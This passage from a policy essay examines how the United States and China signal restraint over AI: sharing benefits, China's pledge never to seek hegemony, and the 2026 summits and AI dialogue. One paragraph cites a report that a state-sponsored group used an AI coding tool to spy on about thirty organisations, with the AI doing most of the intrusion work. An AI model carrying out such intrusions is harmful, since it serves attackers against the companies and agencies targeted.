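| Benefits worth 15 after A wins, which B thinks a restrained A has an even chance of delivering | 84% |
| Benefits worth 15 after A wins, which B is sure a restrained A would deliver | 78% |
| Benefits worth 15 before A wins, which B would lose by attacking | 75% |
| Benefits worth 15 before A wins, which B would keep even if it attacked | 90% |
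| Defences that reduce B's loss from domination from 100 to 40 | 75% |

A promise of future benefits helps even if B doubts it, but B gains nothing from it if A turns out to be aggressive. Benefits that arrive early help more because B receives them whatever A's intentions are, and has something to lose by attacking.

A gift that B can keep whatever it does gives B no reason to hold back. It also wouldn't prove A's good intentions, because an aggressive A would accept the same sunk cost. A benefit gives B a reason to keep the peace because A can withdraw it, but that power is also what worries receivers so much. Once A has its lead, it could use the power to blackmail B.

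Shared defences avoid this difficulty if B can run them without A's help. For example, A could give B an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in the software of power grids. But B might use the system to look for flaws in A's grid, and A might have hidden a weakness in the system. A could share the repairs instead, though B would then depend on A to keep finding the flaws.

Rivals have shared safety information before. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to help prevent collisions. During the Cold War it shared information about permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues think states have a similar incentive to spread solutions to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, because an accident in one country could harm all of them.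 Such sharing makes a catastrophe less likely without requiring trust, but it does not show rivals what the giver would do with a controllable superintelligence.

A rival could also own a share of the gains before anyone wins the AI race. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people around the world. If China held a stake in American companies through such a fund, it would not have to wait for the winner to share. But the companies would still be under American law. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and Chinese officials know that Washington could do the same to their shares. Computing power placed on the rival's own territory, where the rival could seize it, would be harder to take back.

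### Dangerous capabilities and dependence

The most serious objection to sharing is that a model that helps doctors can also help terrorists. Dennis and colleagues worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and point out that nobody can recall downloadable weights if a danger comes to light later. Sharing chips and training methods could also bring more developers to the frontier, where competition may push them to do less safety testing.

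Sharing could start with specialised systems, such as those for health care or farming, which are harder to misuse. Developers could offer general-purpose models only over the internet, where they can refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusers. Companies that rent out computing power could check that customers were not training forbidden models, and future chips might have limits built in. These precautions are sensible, but each leaves more control with the side sharing the technology.

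The supplier's government could later use that control against the countries receiving the benefits. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign model would find it hard to refuse if that government demanded its vote at the United Nations. Dennis and colleagues note that a state that loses promised benefits may end up more vulnerable than if it had never had them. A leading state could also restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then present relaxing the restrictions as generosity.

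A supplier can change the terms even when it has no quarrel with the recipients. In January 2025 the Biden administration divided the world into three groups for sales of advanced AI chips, with almost no limits for close allies, controls on most other countries and a ban for those under arms embargoes. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule before it took effect, and the administration did so in May. Countries in the middle group had done nothing to cause either change.

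One answer is to help receivers build their own skills, data centres and companies, so that losing a supplier would be an inconvenience rather than a disaster. Receivers could also use downloadable models and buy from both the United States and China. But O'Keefe warns that a country might take the chips and weights and then leave the agreement. He wants a way of sharing that empowers receivers but still works if they defect, and admits that designing it may require new technical and political tools.

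The dilemma is sharpest between the United States and China. Neither would run its armed forces or power grid on a model that the other could switch off, so offering such access would do little to reassure the other side. The weights of the best models would be worth much more to a rival, but a government that handed them over would give away much of its lead.

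## China's pledge never to seek hegemony

Along with its offers to share AI, China promises never to seek hegemony, however strong it becomes. Chinese leaders have repeated this promise for more than fifty years. It is the closest thing China has to a standing renunciation of dominance, and it is easy to misread in English.

### What the word means

In English, a hegemon is a state with enough power to lead or control others. The Chinese word, *ba* (霸), also carries a moral judgement. *Hegemony in Chinese* (Nordin, 2014) points out that the character also appears in words for taking by force, aggressiveness and despotic conduct. Chinese officials use "hegemonism" (*baquan zhuyi*) to mean bullying. By this definition, a state could be by far the strongest in the world without being a hegemon, if it left the others alone.

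*Hegemony and the Chinese Grand Strategy* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article by an American business student, explains that a hegemon, in the Communist Party's sense, is a state that forces others to act against their own interests. Under this definition, a state can gain any amount of influence by helping others grow stronger without becoming a hegemon.

China has therefore promised only that it won't use a lead against others, so it could race to build superintelligence without breaking its promise. An American official could use the same definition to argue that American leadership in AI is harmless.

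Yan Xuetong, a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations, contrasts *ba* (hegemony) with *wang*, translated as "humane authority". A *wang* power leads by moral example, and other states follow because they admire it. Yan sees the United States as a *ba* power and thinks China could become a *wang* power. Nordin objects that this still puts one country at the top, and that some Chinese writers treat any doubt about China's good values as a misunderstanding. If the leading state decides for itself whether it is humane, other states have little protection against it.

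### From Mao to Xi

China made the promise to the United States in February 1972, during President Nixon's visit. In the Shanghai Communiqué, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces, China stated that it "will never be a superpower" and that it opposed hegemony of any kind. The two governments also agreed that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region, a clause that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still highlights in its account of the visit. They added that they would oppose any other country's attempt to do so, meaning the Soviet Union's. China and Japan put similar wording into a peace treaty in 1978, which made China's promise to Japan legally binding. But neither text defines hegemony or specifies who would decide whether a country had sought it.

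Around the end of 1972, Mao Zedong told the Chinese people to dig tunnels deep, store grain everywhere and never seek hegemony. He was adapting a scholar's famous fourteenth-century advice to the rebel leader Zhu Yuanzhang to build high walls, store plenty of grain and be slow to call himself king. Zhu took the advice and later founded the Ming dynasty. Mao spoke of renouncing hegemony rather than delaying a claim to it, but a suspicious reader who knew the original might not be reassured.

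Deng Xiaoping, then a vice premier, gave the fullest version of the pledge at the United Nations on 10 April 1974. Deng (1974), in *Speech By Chairman of the Delegation of the People’s Republic of China*, defined a superpower as an imperialist country that subjects others to "aggression, interference, control, subversion or plunder" and strives for world hegemony. He said that China would never seek to be one, and that if it ever did "play the tyrant in the world", other peoples should expose it, oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it.

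Deng seemed to bind China to its pledge by inviting foreigners to overthrow its government if it broke its word, which governments rarely do. But the penalty would have required other countries to agree that China had become a tyrant and to be strong enough to act. China was also poor and much weaker than either superpower, so an insincere government would have given up almost nothing by making the promise, as with the no-first-use pledge ten years earlier.

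Deng dismissed the arms control talks between Washington and Moscow as "empty talk" and called their agreements "a facade and a deception". He also told the delegates that a big socialist country would inevitably become a superpower if it restored capitalism. Four years later he began opening China's economy to private business and foreign investment. Ocampo (2014), a left-wing Filipino columnist, quoted Deng's words against China and thought that capitalism had plainly returned there.

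In February 1979, China under Deng invaded Vietnam, an early test of the promise. Chinese officials called the invasion a counter-attack in self-defence and accused Vietnam of seeking regional hegemony. Chinese troops left within about a month, and China did not try to rule the country. But Vietnam's leaders learned that China could invade a neighbour and still consider its promise kept.

As China grew richer, its leaders began to address the worry that a rising state behaves well only until it is strong. In a 2005 white paper quoted by Nordin, the government promised not to seek hegemony "in the future when it gets stronger". Its stated reason was that the Chinese had always loved peace and had "a pacific culture", but a rival cannot check a claim about national character. In December 2017 Xi Jinping renewed the promise for every stage of China's development. *Never Seek Hegemony* (2022),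 from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls this a pledge to the international community that China "has not and will never betray".

China's government repeated the pledge in November 2025, in the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The government wrote that China "will never seek hegemony or expansion" or try to build spheres of influence. That sentence names China and has no conditions. Elsewhere in the paper, the government accuses "a certain country", unmistakably the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority".

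### The AI statements

Chinese diplomats came close to renouncing AI dominance in December 2021, when they submitted a paper on military AI to a United Nations weapons conference. The *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) calls on countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It adds that nobody should use military AI to start a war or "pursue hegemony".

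Here China rejects a degree of superiority as well as bad conduct, so these sentences go further than the general pledge. But they are about "countries", and China never says that it will itself refrain. A government could also build a very large lead and deny that it was "absolute". In the same paragraphs, the ministry accepts that countries will keep developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence.

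Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, was a little more direct when he presented the paper, saying that China "opposes the use of AI technologies to seek absolute military superiority", according to SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. Opposing something is weaker than promising not to do it, but a Chinese government that openly sought such superiority would at least have to explain Li's words. In April 2025, China made much the same request of all countries in a submission to the United Nations, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025).

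China's better-known *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) does not contain the word "hegemony" in its English version or the usual Chinese equivalent, 霸权, in its Chinese text. In it, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. These phrases describe American export controls on chips fairly well. Commentators often credit China with rejecting AI hegemony in the initiative, and state media may have caused some of the confusion. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) contrasted the initiative with American restrictions "aimed at preserving its hegemony".

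In the English version, China opposes using "AI technologies" to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, while the Chinese version refers to using an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势). The Chinese wording is therefore closer to a rule about how a leading state should behave, but it covers propaganda and political interference and doesn't mention military force.

A similar difference appeared in September 2025, when a vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke in New York at the launch of a UN dialogue on AI. In the full text, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), he urged countries to prevent AI "from becoming an instrument of hegemony", which could apply to any country, including China. In the official summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs,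 2025), he opposed its use "as a tool to maintain hegemony". The summary's wording applies only to a state that already has hegemony, which in Chinese usage means the United States.

When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he did not use the word "hegemony". In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also objected to governments that put their own security above everyone else's, but did not name any.

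Ten days later, on 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) called American threats of sanctions typical acts of "artificial intelligence hegemonism" (人工智能霸权主义), in a statement that the newsletter Sinocism published in Chinese and English. American officials had accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against companies that did this covertly, and Moonshot denied the charge. On 9 September, after three American agencies had issued a warning about distillation, the ministry also accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power" (*Ministry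 of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

In *Digital Hegemony*, Chen traces a similar phrase in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, to a January 2015 criticism of Google. The paper used it again in 2019 after Washington blacklisted the Chinese technology company Huawei.

The commerce ministry used "hegemony" in the usual Chinese sense, since it objected to threats and not to the quality of American models. But Deng's examples of superpower behaviour had included aggression and plunder, while the ministry applied the term to possible trade penalties. By that standard, China's own restrictions on rare-earth exports in 2025 would be hegemonic too. A rival would find it hard to rely on China's pledge, because China can define the term broadly when describing American conduct and narrowly when describing its own.

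Very few of these statements restrict China in particular.

| Date | Statement | Who is supposed to show restraint |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper on military AI | All countries, especially major ones |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | All countries, in terms that fit American export controls |
| April 2025 | Submission to the UN on military AI | All countries, especially major ones |
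| September 2025 | Ma's speech | Everyone in the full text, but the United States in the summary |
| November 2025 | General pledge in the arms control white paper | China, by name, in its defence policy as a whole |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | All countries |
| July and September 2026 | Commerce ministry statements | The United States |

The statements addressed to all countries still have some value. China is one of the major countries, so a diplomat could fairly quote the 2021 paper to a Chinese general. But a rival trying to judge China's intentions would learn more from one sentence about what China itself won't do with AI.

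### What China has done

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A country can lead in AI without dominating others, so this goal doesn't break the pledge never to seek hegemony. The plan also called for AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment, and in 2022 Xi told the party congress that China would develop unmanned, intelligent combat forces faster. Such forces could be used for defence as well as coercion, so foreign analysts can't infer much about China's aims from its efforts to build them.

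China's use of AI against other countries would be better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, by the American critics Dodge and Hochberg (2026), cites Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to try to spy on about thirty companies and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and roughly four of the break-ins succeeded. This was espionage, which nearly every major power practises and which falls short of coercion. But some of the skills needed to steal a government's files would also help an attacker shut down its computers.

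China's record at the United Nations looks better. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI skills. China also supported a new UN scientific panel on AI and the dialogue that Ma helped launch. These bodies can study and discuss the technology, but they can't inspect a data centre or stop a weapons project, so even an aggressive China would lose little by supporting them.

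In July 2026 China went beyond statements when the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier, was established in Shanghai. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years and said that China would let 30 countries use its AI system for severe-weather warnings. Foreigners can count both the places and the countries. In October the foreign ministry was still inviting more countries to join the organisation, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a comment published shortly before the conference, questioned whether China would pay for its ambitions in global governance. The promised places average 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, which does not settle that question.

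### The view from Washington

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours international limits on AI because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to make American companies comply, while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies don't have to. They also think China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They consider verification nearly impossible because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing campaigns.

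The argument that China was lagging is the strongest of these. In 2021, China would have asked others to renounce "absolute military advantage" whether or not it was sincere, because the United States was the country most likely to gain that advantage. The argument has weakened as Chinese models have improved, and it would fail if China took the lead and kept asking others to renounce that advantage.

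The prediction that China would cheat rests partly on the examples of Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. Those cases are good reasons to insist on inspections, but they don't show what China's leaders intend. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should go as fast as it can and deny China chips, software and skilled people, a policy Chinese officials would see as a clear example of hegemony. No Chinese promise could change that policy, since Dodge and Hochberg expect China to break any promise it makes.

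Other Western analysts see a contest over who writes the rules. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) interprets the 2025 white paper as an attempt to shape security norms in AI, space and cyberspace while challenging American behaviour. A country can want to write the rules without wanting to dominate others, but the rules China prefers would restrict American export controls more than China's own arms programmes.

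### The view from Asia and the developing world

China's neighbours can judge its pledge not to bully smaller countries by its actions as well as its statements. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea, in a case brought by the Philippines. China refused to accept the ruling, and its coastguard has since used water cannon against Philippine boats.

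In its analysis of the white paper, the Sydney university UTS (2025) describes a tradition in Chinese arms control that values military modernisation and secrecy above reassurance. In the white paper, China's government also puts openness about intentions ahead of openness about forces, which suits a country with a small arsenal to protect. Its disarmament ambassador did the same in October 2026.

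Taiwan is the hardest case for the pledge because China regards the island as part of its own territory. In China's official view, an attack on Taiwan would be an internal matter and could not count as hegemony, so the pledge does not cover the war that American and Taiwanese planners fear most. Johanna Costigan, discussing Xi's speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, suggests the smaller test of whether Beijing would support the language model that Taiwan is developing to depend less on Chinese ones. The model is trained on local government data and minority languages. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not erode cultural diversity, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

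Costigan also thinks the effect of Xi's words should be judged outside Washington. American officials are ready to dismiss them, but Xi was mainly addressing countries that have no leading AI company and worry about being shut out. An analyst who attended the conference similarly told PBS that the speech signaled China could be a reliable partner for the developing world. To governments worried about being shut out, American export controls may look like a more immediate threat than Chinese superintelligence.

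Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst in the same *Forum*, agrees that the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found such organisations. Schaefer also sees it as a way to make poorer countries dependent on Chinese AI, and is waiting to see whether a broader range of them sign up. If many do, that will show they want cheap models and training, but they might accept both without believing China's pledge never to seek hegemony.

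### A more hopeful reading

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty banning superintelligence, takes Chinese statements more seriously. Its July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, collects them as evidence that China wants to coordinate with others on AI risks. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos about "reckless competition among countries". Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and spoke in Shanghai of the need to "forestall loss of control". MIRI also quotes Chinese scientists who fear that superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

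MIRI's memo does not cite the pledge never to seek hegemony. The statements it cites are more believable, because even a government that wanted to dominate the world would not want its own AI to escape. For the same reason, they provide little evidence of whether China wants to dominate. They do suggest that the two countries could work together on accidents without first settling that question.

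China's leaders may not mean quite what MIRI hopes. In the DigiChina discussion, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology as well as to safety. Xi's reference to losing control of AI was his first known mention of that risk. Arcesati thinks it could lead to more safety research or just to tighter regulation of companies. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real but modest change. Officials treated the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant when Chinese models were far behind, but they have started to pay attention now that Chinese companies are approaching the frontier.

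As a sign of China's willingness to engage, MIRI first cites the 2017 plan, which also set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. China's leaders evidently saw no conflict between engaging and leading. American officials who want both safe AI and American leadership should easily understand that view.

### A promise that would cost an aggressive China more

The easiest way for China to improve its pledge would be to reword it. China has asked all countries to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI, and it could say that it will refrain too. It could also replace "hegemony" with a list of acts it would not commit, such as using AI to disable another country's power grid or interfere with its nuclear command. China would lose very little by ruling out acts it did not plan to commit, but if it committed them anyway, it could no longer deny breaking its word. The governments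 it has courted in Shanghai could then hold it to a specific promise, although a China with a decisive lead might not care what they thought.

Accepting inspections would be riskier for an aggressive government, and China has some experience of them. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. China's State Council Information Office presents this record with some pride, and it suggests that Chinese companies could admit foreign inspectors. China could offer to open its largest data centres to inspectors on the same terms as American data centres. As with nuclear inspections, a government that cheated would risk much more than an honest one. But data centres hold more sensitive information than most chemical plants, so the American government might well be the one to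 refuse.

A promise not to use AI to coerce or attack Taiwan would impress Washington more than either of these. An aggressive China would give up a great deal by making it, but even a Chinese government with no aggressive aims toward any other country would probably refuse, because it regards Taiwan as Chinese territory. The United States would therefore learn very little from a refusal about what China would do with a decisive lead over everyone else.

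## How far Washington has softened its talk of dominance

The American government has no standing pledge like China's, and since January 2025 its written policy has been to keep its "global AI dominance". But President Trump met Xi Jinping three times in 2026, and their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. After the third meeting, Trump spoke in favour of "minimum guardrails". To judge whether American aims had changed or only the tone, a Chinese official would have to ask whether a government that still wanted to dominate China would have said the same things.

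### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that both presidents wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, stability usually means that neither side gains by striking first. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs defined the phrase more broadly, to include cooperation as "the mainstay" and competition "within proper limits". An American promise to limit competition would have been a real concession, but the White House did not repeat China's wording.

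Beijing had proposed the phrase, and analysts at the Carnegie Endowment were surprised that Trump accepted it. They thought his acceptance was significant even though the two governments probably understood the phrase differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* also stressed that China had given the phrase much more political content than Washington had.

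The White House left AI out of its fact sheet. A Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI. Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed this only loosely in television interviews, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* transcribes. Trump told Fox News that "we are leading China by a lot" and that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". A moment later, he said he wanted some guardrails anyway.

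Bessent said the talks would aim to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". Researchers at Shanghai's Fudan University wrote in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that this moved attention from military competition between the two countries to a threat they shared. Keeping AI from non-state actors would not limit what either government did with its own AI.

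American and Chinese officials had held one earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. That round produced no joint statement, and a second never took place. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Bessent would lead the new talks, the first devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. China's commerce ministry later described the session as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side in Geneva. Because AI is now attached to the trade talks, officials will meet often, but Chinese analysts may wonder whether the Americans are being agreeable about AI to increase exports such as soybeans.

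Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of results. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for "AI incidents". The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's list does not use the term.

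The American name for the dialogue is misleading. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and told the United Nations that week that American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead. The dialogue is therefore about AI in general, not superintelligence in particular. Trump may also have meant AI in general when he said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If an American president now promised not to build super intelligence, foreign governments would first have to ask what he meant by the term.

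Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But the article quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" and less dependent on the two leaders' friendship.

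### Eleven days in November

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. American policy looked quite different from one day to the next.

| Date | What the American government did or said |
|---|---|
| 10 November | Bessent says the two countries must cooperate on AI risks but "harbor no illusions" about their differences |
| By 16 November | The United States signs an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries |
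| 16 November | The Commerce Department tightens limits on China's access to advanced AI chips |
| 19 November, before the meeting with Xi | Trump tells Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposes "robust regulation" of AI |
| 19 November, after the meeting | Trump says it is good to have "at least minimum guardrails" |
| 20 November | Bessent announces an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, and says American companies must keep their lead |

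Bessent had raised expectations in his speech of 10 November, saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The chip rules were more concrete. They covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies could rent the use of chips they could not import. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported that the United States had moved to stop several countries from providing this remote access. Asked about the pact with nine countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles and to dividing the field by ideology, according to the state-run China News Service.

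The accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen do not match. Trump told NBC that they had discussed AI and favoured minimum guardrails, but "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent described an agreement on military decisions, which he called one of the trip's main achievements. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes neither agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, and the two sides agree to draw up an "action plan" for strategic stability. If the Americans accused China of breaking the Shenzhen agreement on AI, Chinese officials could reply that their record contains no such agreement.

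Even Bessent's version is unclear. In the interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke only of "major" military operations. A warship that automatically shoots down incoming drones would break the first rule but not the second.

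The dialogue has made little visible progress since September. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster, said in early October that negotiators had run short of time in Washington and left the specific issues for November. On 8 October Mao Ning declined to say when the dialogue would meet or who would attend, and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session in November. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

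### Why the signals are hard to read

Trump has told American voters for months that the country is winning the AI race, and he can't easily tell Xi the opposite because those voters would hear it too. In May, Bessent addressed both audiences when he argued that China would discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead. This may have protected him from critics at home who consider such talks weak. But it also presented the American lead as the condition for talking, which seems unlikely to reassure a country that fears that lead.

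Domestic politics can also make a policy look more hostile than it is. The November chip rules followed a scandal over spying allegations involving Nvidia, the main American maker of AI chips. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless. The administration may have tightened the rules partly to look firm at home. A planner in Beijing could not tell from the rules alone whether the motive was embarrassment, fear of Chinese cyberattacks or a wish to hold China back.

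Departments have also disagreed with each other. Bessent voiced disagreements with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, then played them down by saying that everyone was following the president's instructions. After the Beijing summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. Bessent can describe a rule about military AI on television, but as treasury secretary he has no command over the forces it would apply to.

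In May, Trump contradicted himself within minutes about whether the leaders had discussed chip controls. The Fudan researchers recount that he first said the issue "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had told reporters the day before that it had not been a major topic.

Reports differ even on the wording of Trump's prepared statement in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, has him opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has him opposing "globalist" regulation. "Robust" would mean he was rejecting strict rules of any kind, whereas "globalist" would mean he was rejecting international rules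 in particular, which a treaty with China would need.

The Washington Examiner reported that in October Trump had also announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. A foreigner who did not know about the renaming might take it for a crash programme to build superintelligence. Neither the name nor the choice of an intelligence chief shows whether its main job is to manage risks or to keep the United States ahead.

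Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is an even chance that the American government is restrained. She expects nine in ten restrained governments to speak warmly at a summit, but also eight in ten aggressive ones, since both would like a trade deal. Warm words should therefore raise her estimate only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the government then imposes new chip controls, which she expects from six in ten restrained governments and nine in ten aggressive ones, her estimate should fall to 43 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a friendly summit accompanied by an unfriendly policy can leave a rival more suspicious than before.

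### Did either government renounce anything?

At the three summits, neither government promised to stay away from superintelligence, avoid a sprint, refrain from using a lead or share the gains with the other. The announcements also left in place the 2025 orders that make AI dominance American policy. On the day the White House published its fact sheet on the September visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the menu at the top of the page listed "Lead the World in AI" first among the administration's priorities. "Lead" is milder than "dominate", but a website menu is weak evidence of a change in policy.

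Trump's own position has changed less than the headlines suggest. In May he said guardrails were hard to combine with competition but he wanted some. In September he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he wanted a minimum, and in the same week he told Asia-Pacific leaders he was proud that the United States was the world leader in AI. The clearest change since May is that the two governments have agreed on a forum and a channel, which have some value even if Trump's aims have not changed.

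The agreement on military decisions comes closest to a restriction, if China accepts that it exists. It would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. A country that kept humans in charge might respond more slowly in battle. But a government could obey the rule and still use AI to dominate others, for instance by having an officer approve a list of targets that AI had chosen. Outsiders could hardly check whether the officer had read the list. An insincere government would give up very little by agreeing, as with China's earlier calls for human control of AI.

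Xi conceded no more than Trump did. He called for AI to stay under human control, but China's accounts of the three meetings contain no limit on what China will build or how it will use any lead it gains.

### How observers judged the change

Chinese officials have welcomed the talks, and in late September they called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The state broadcaster's commentary was also more optimistic than it would have been a few months earlier. Its writer had interviewed people involved in unofficial talks between the two countries and concluded that both governments were willing to cooperate and now had to work out how.

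Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and other Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest in an AI summit to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected tighter American controls, which followed in November. If Chinese leaders share this view of Washington's motives, a softer American tone will not persuade them that the United States is restrained, and may encourage them to wait for better terms.

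The Fudan researchers took the American change more seriously. They thought Washington had publicly treated China as a peer in AI for the first time, but they did not think it had softened its technology policy. Around the time of the May summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. But the American government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. The researchers saw the arrangement as a compromise between earning money in China and holding China back. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips when they wrote, and in November Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders".

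They also called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. Chip sales are easier to verify than intentions, but an American decision to sell would be stronger evidence of restraint than a refusal would be of hostility. A government bent on dominance would hate to give up part of its lead by selling China its best chips, but a restrained government that feared Chinese cyberattacks might also refuse to sell them.

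Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the presidents held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the improvement in relations.

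### Talking without trust

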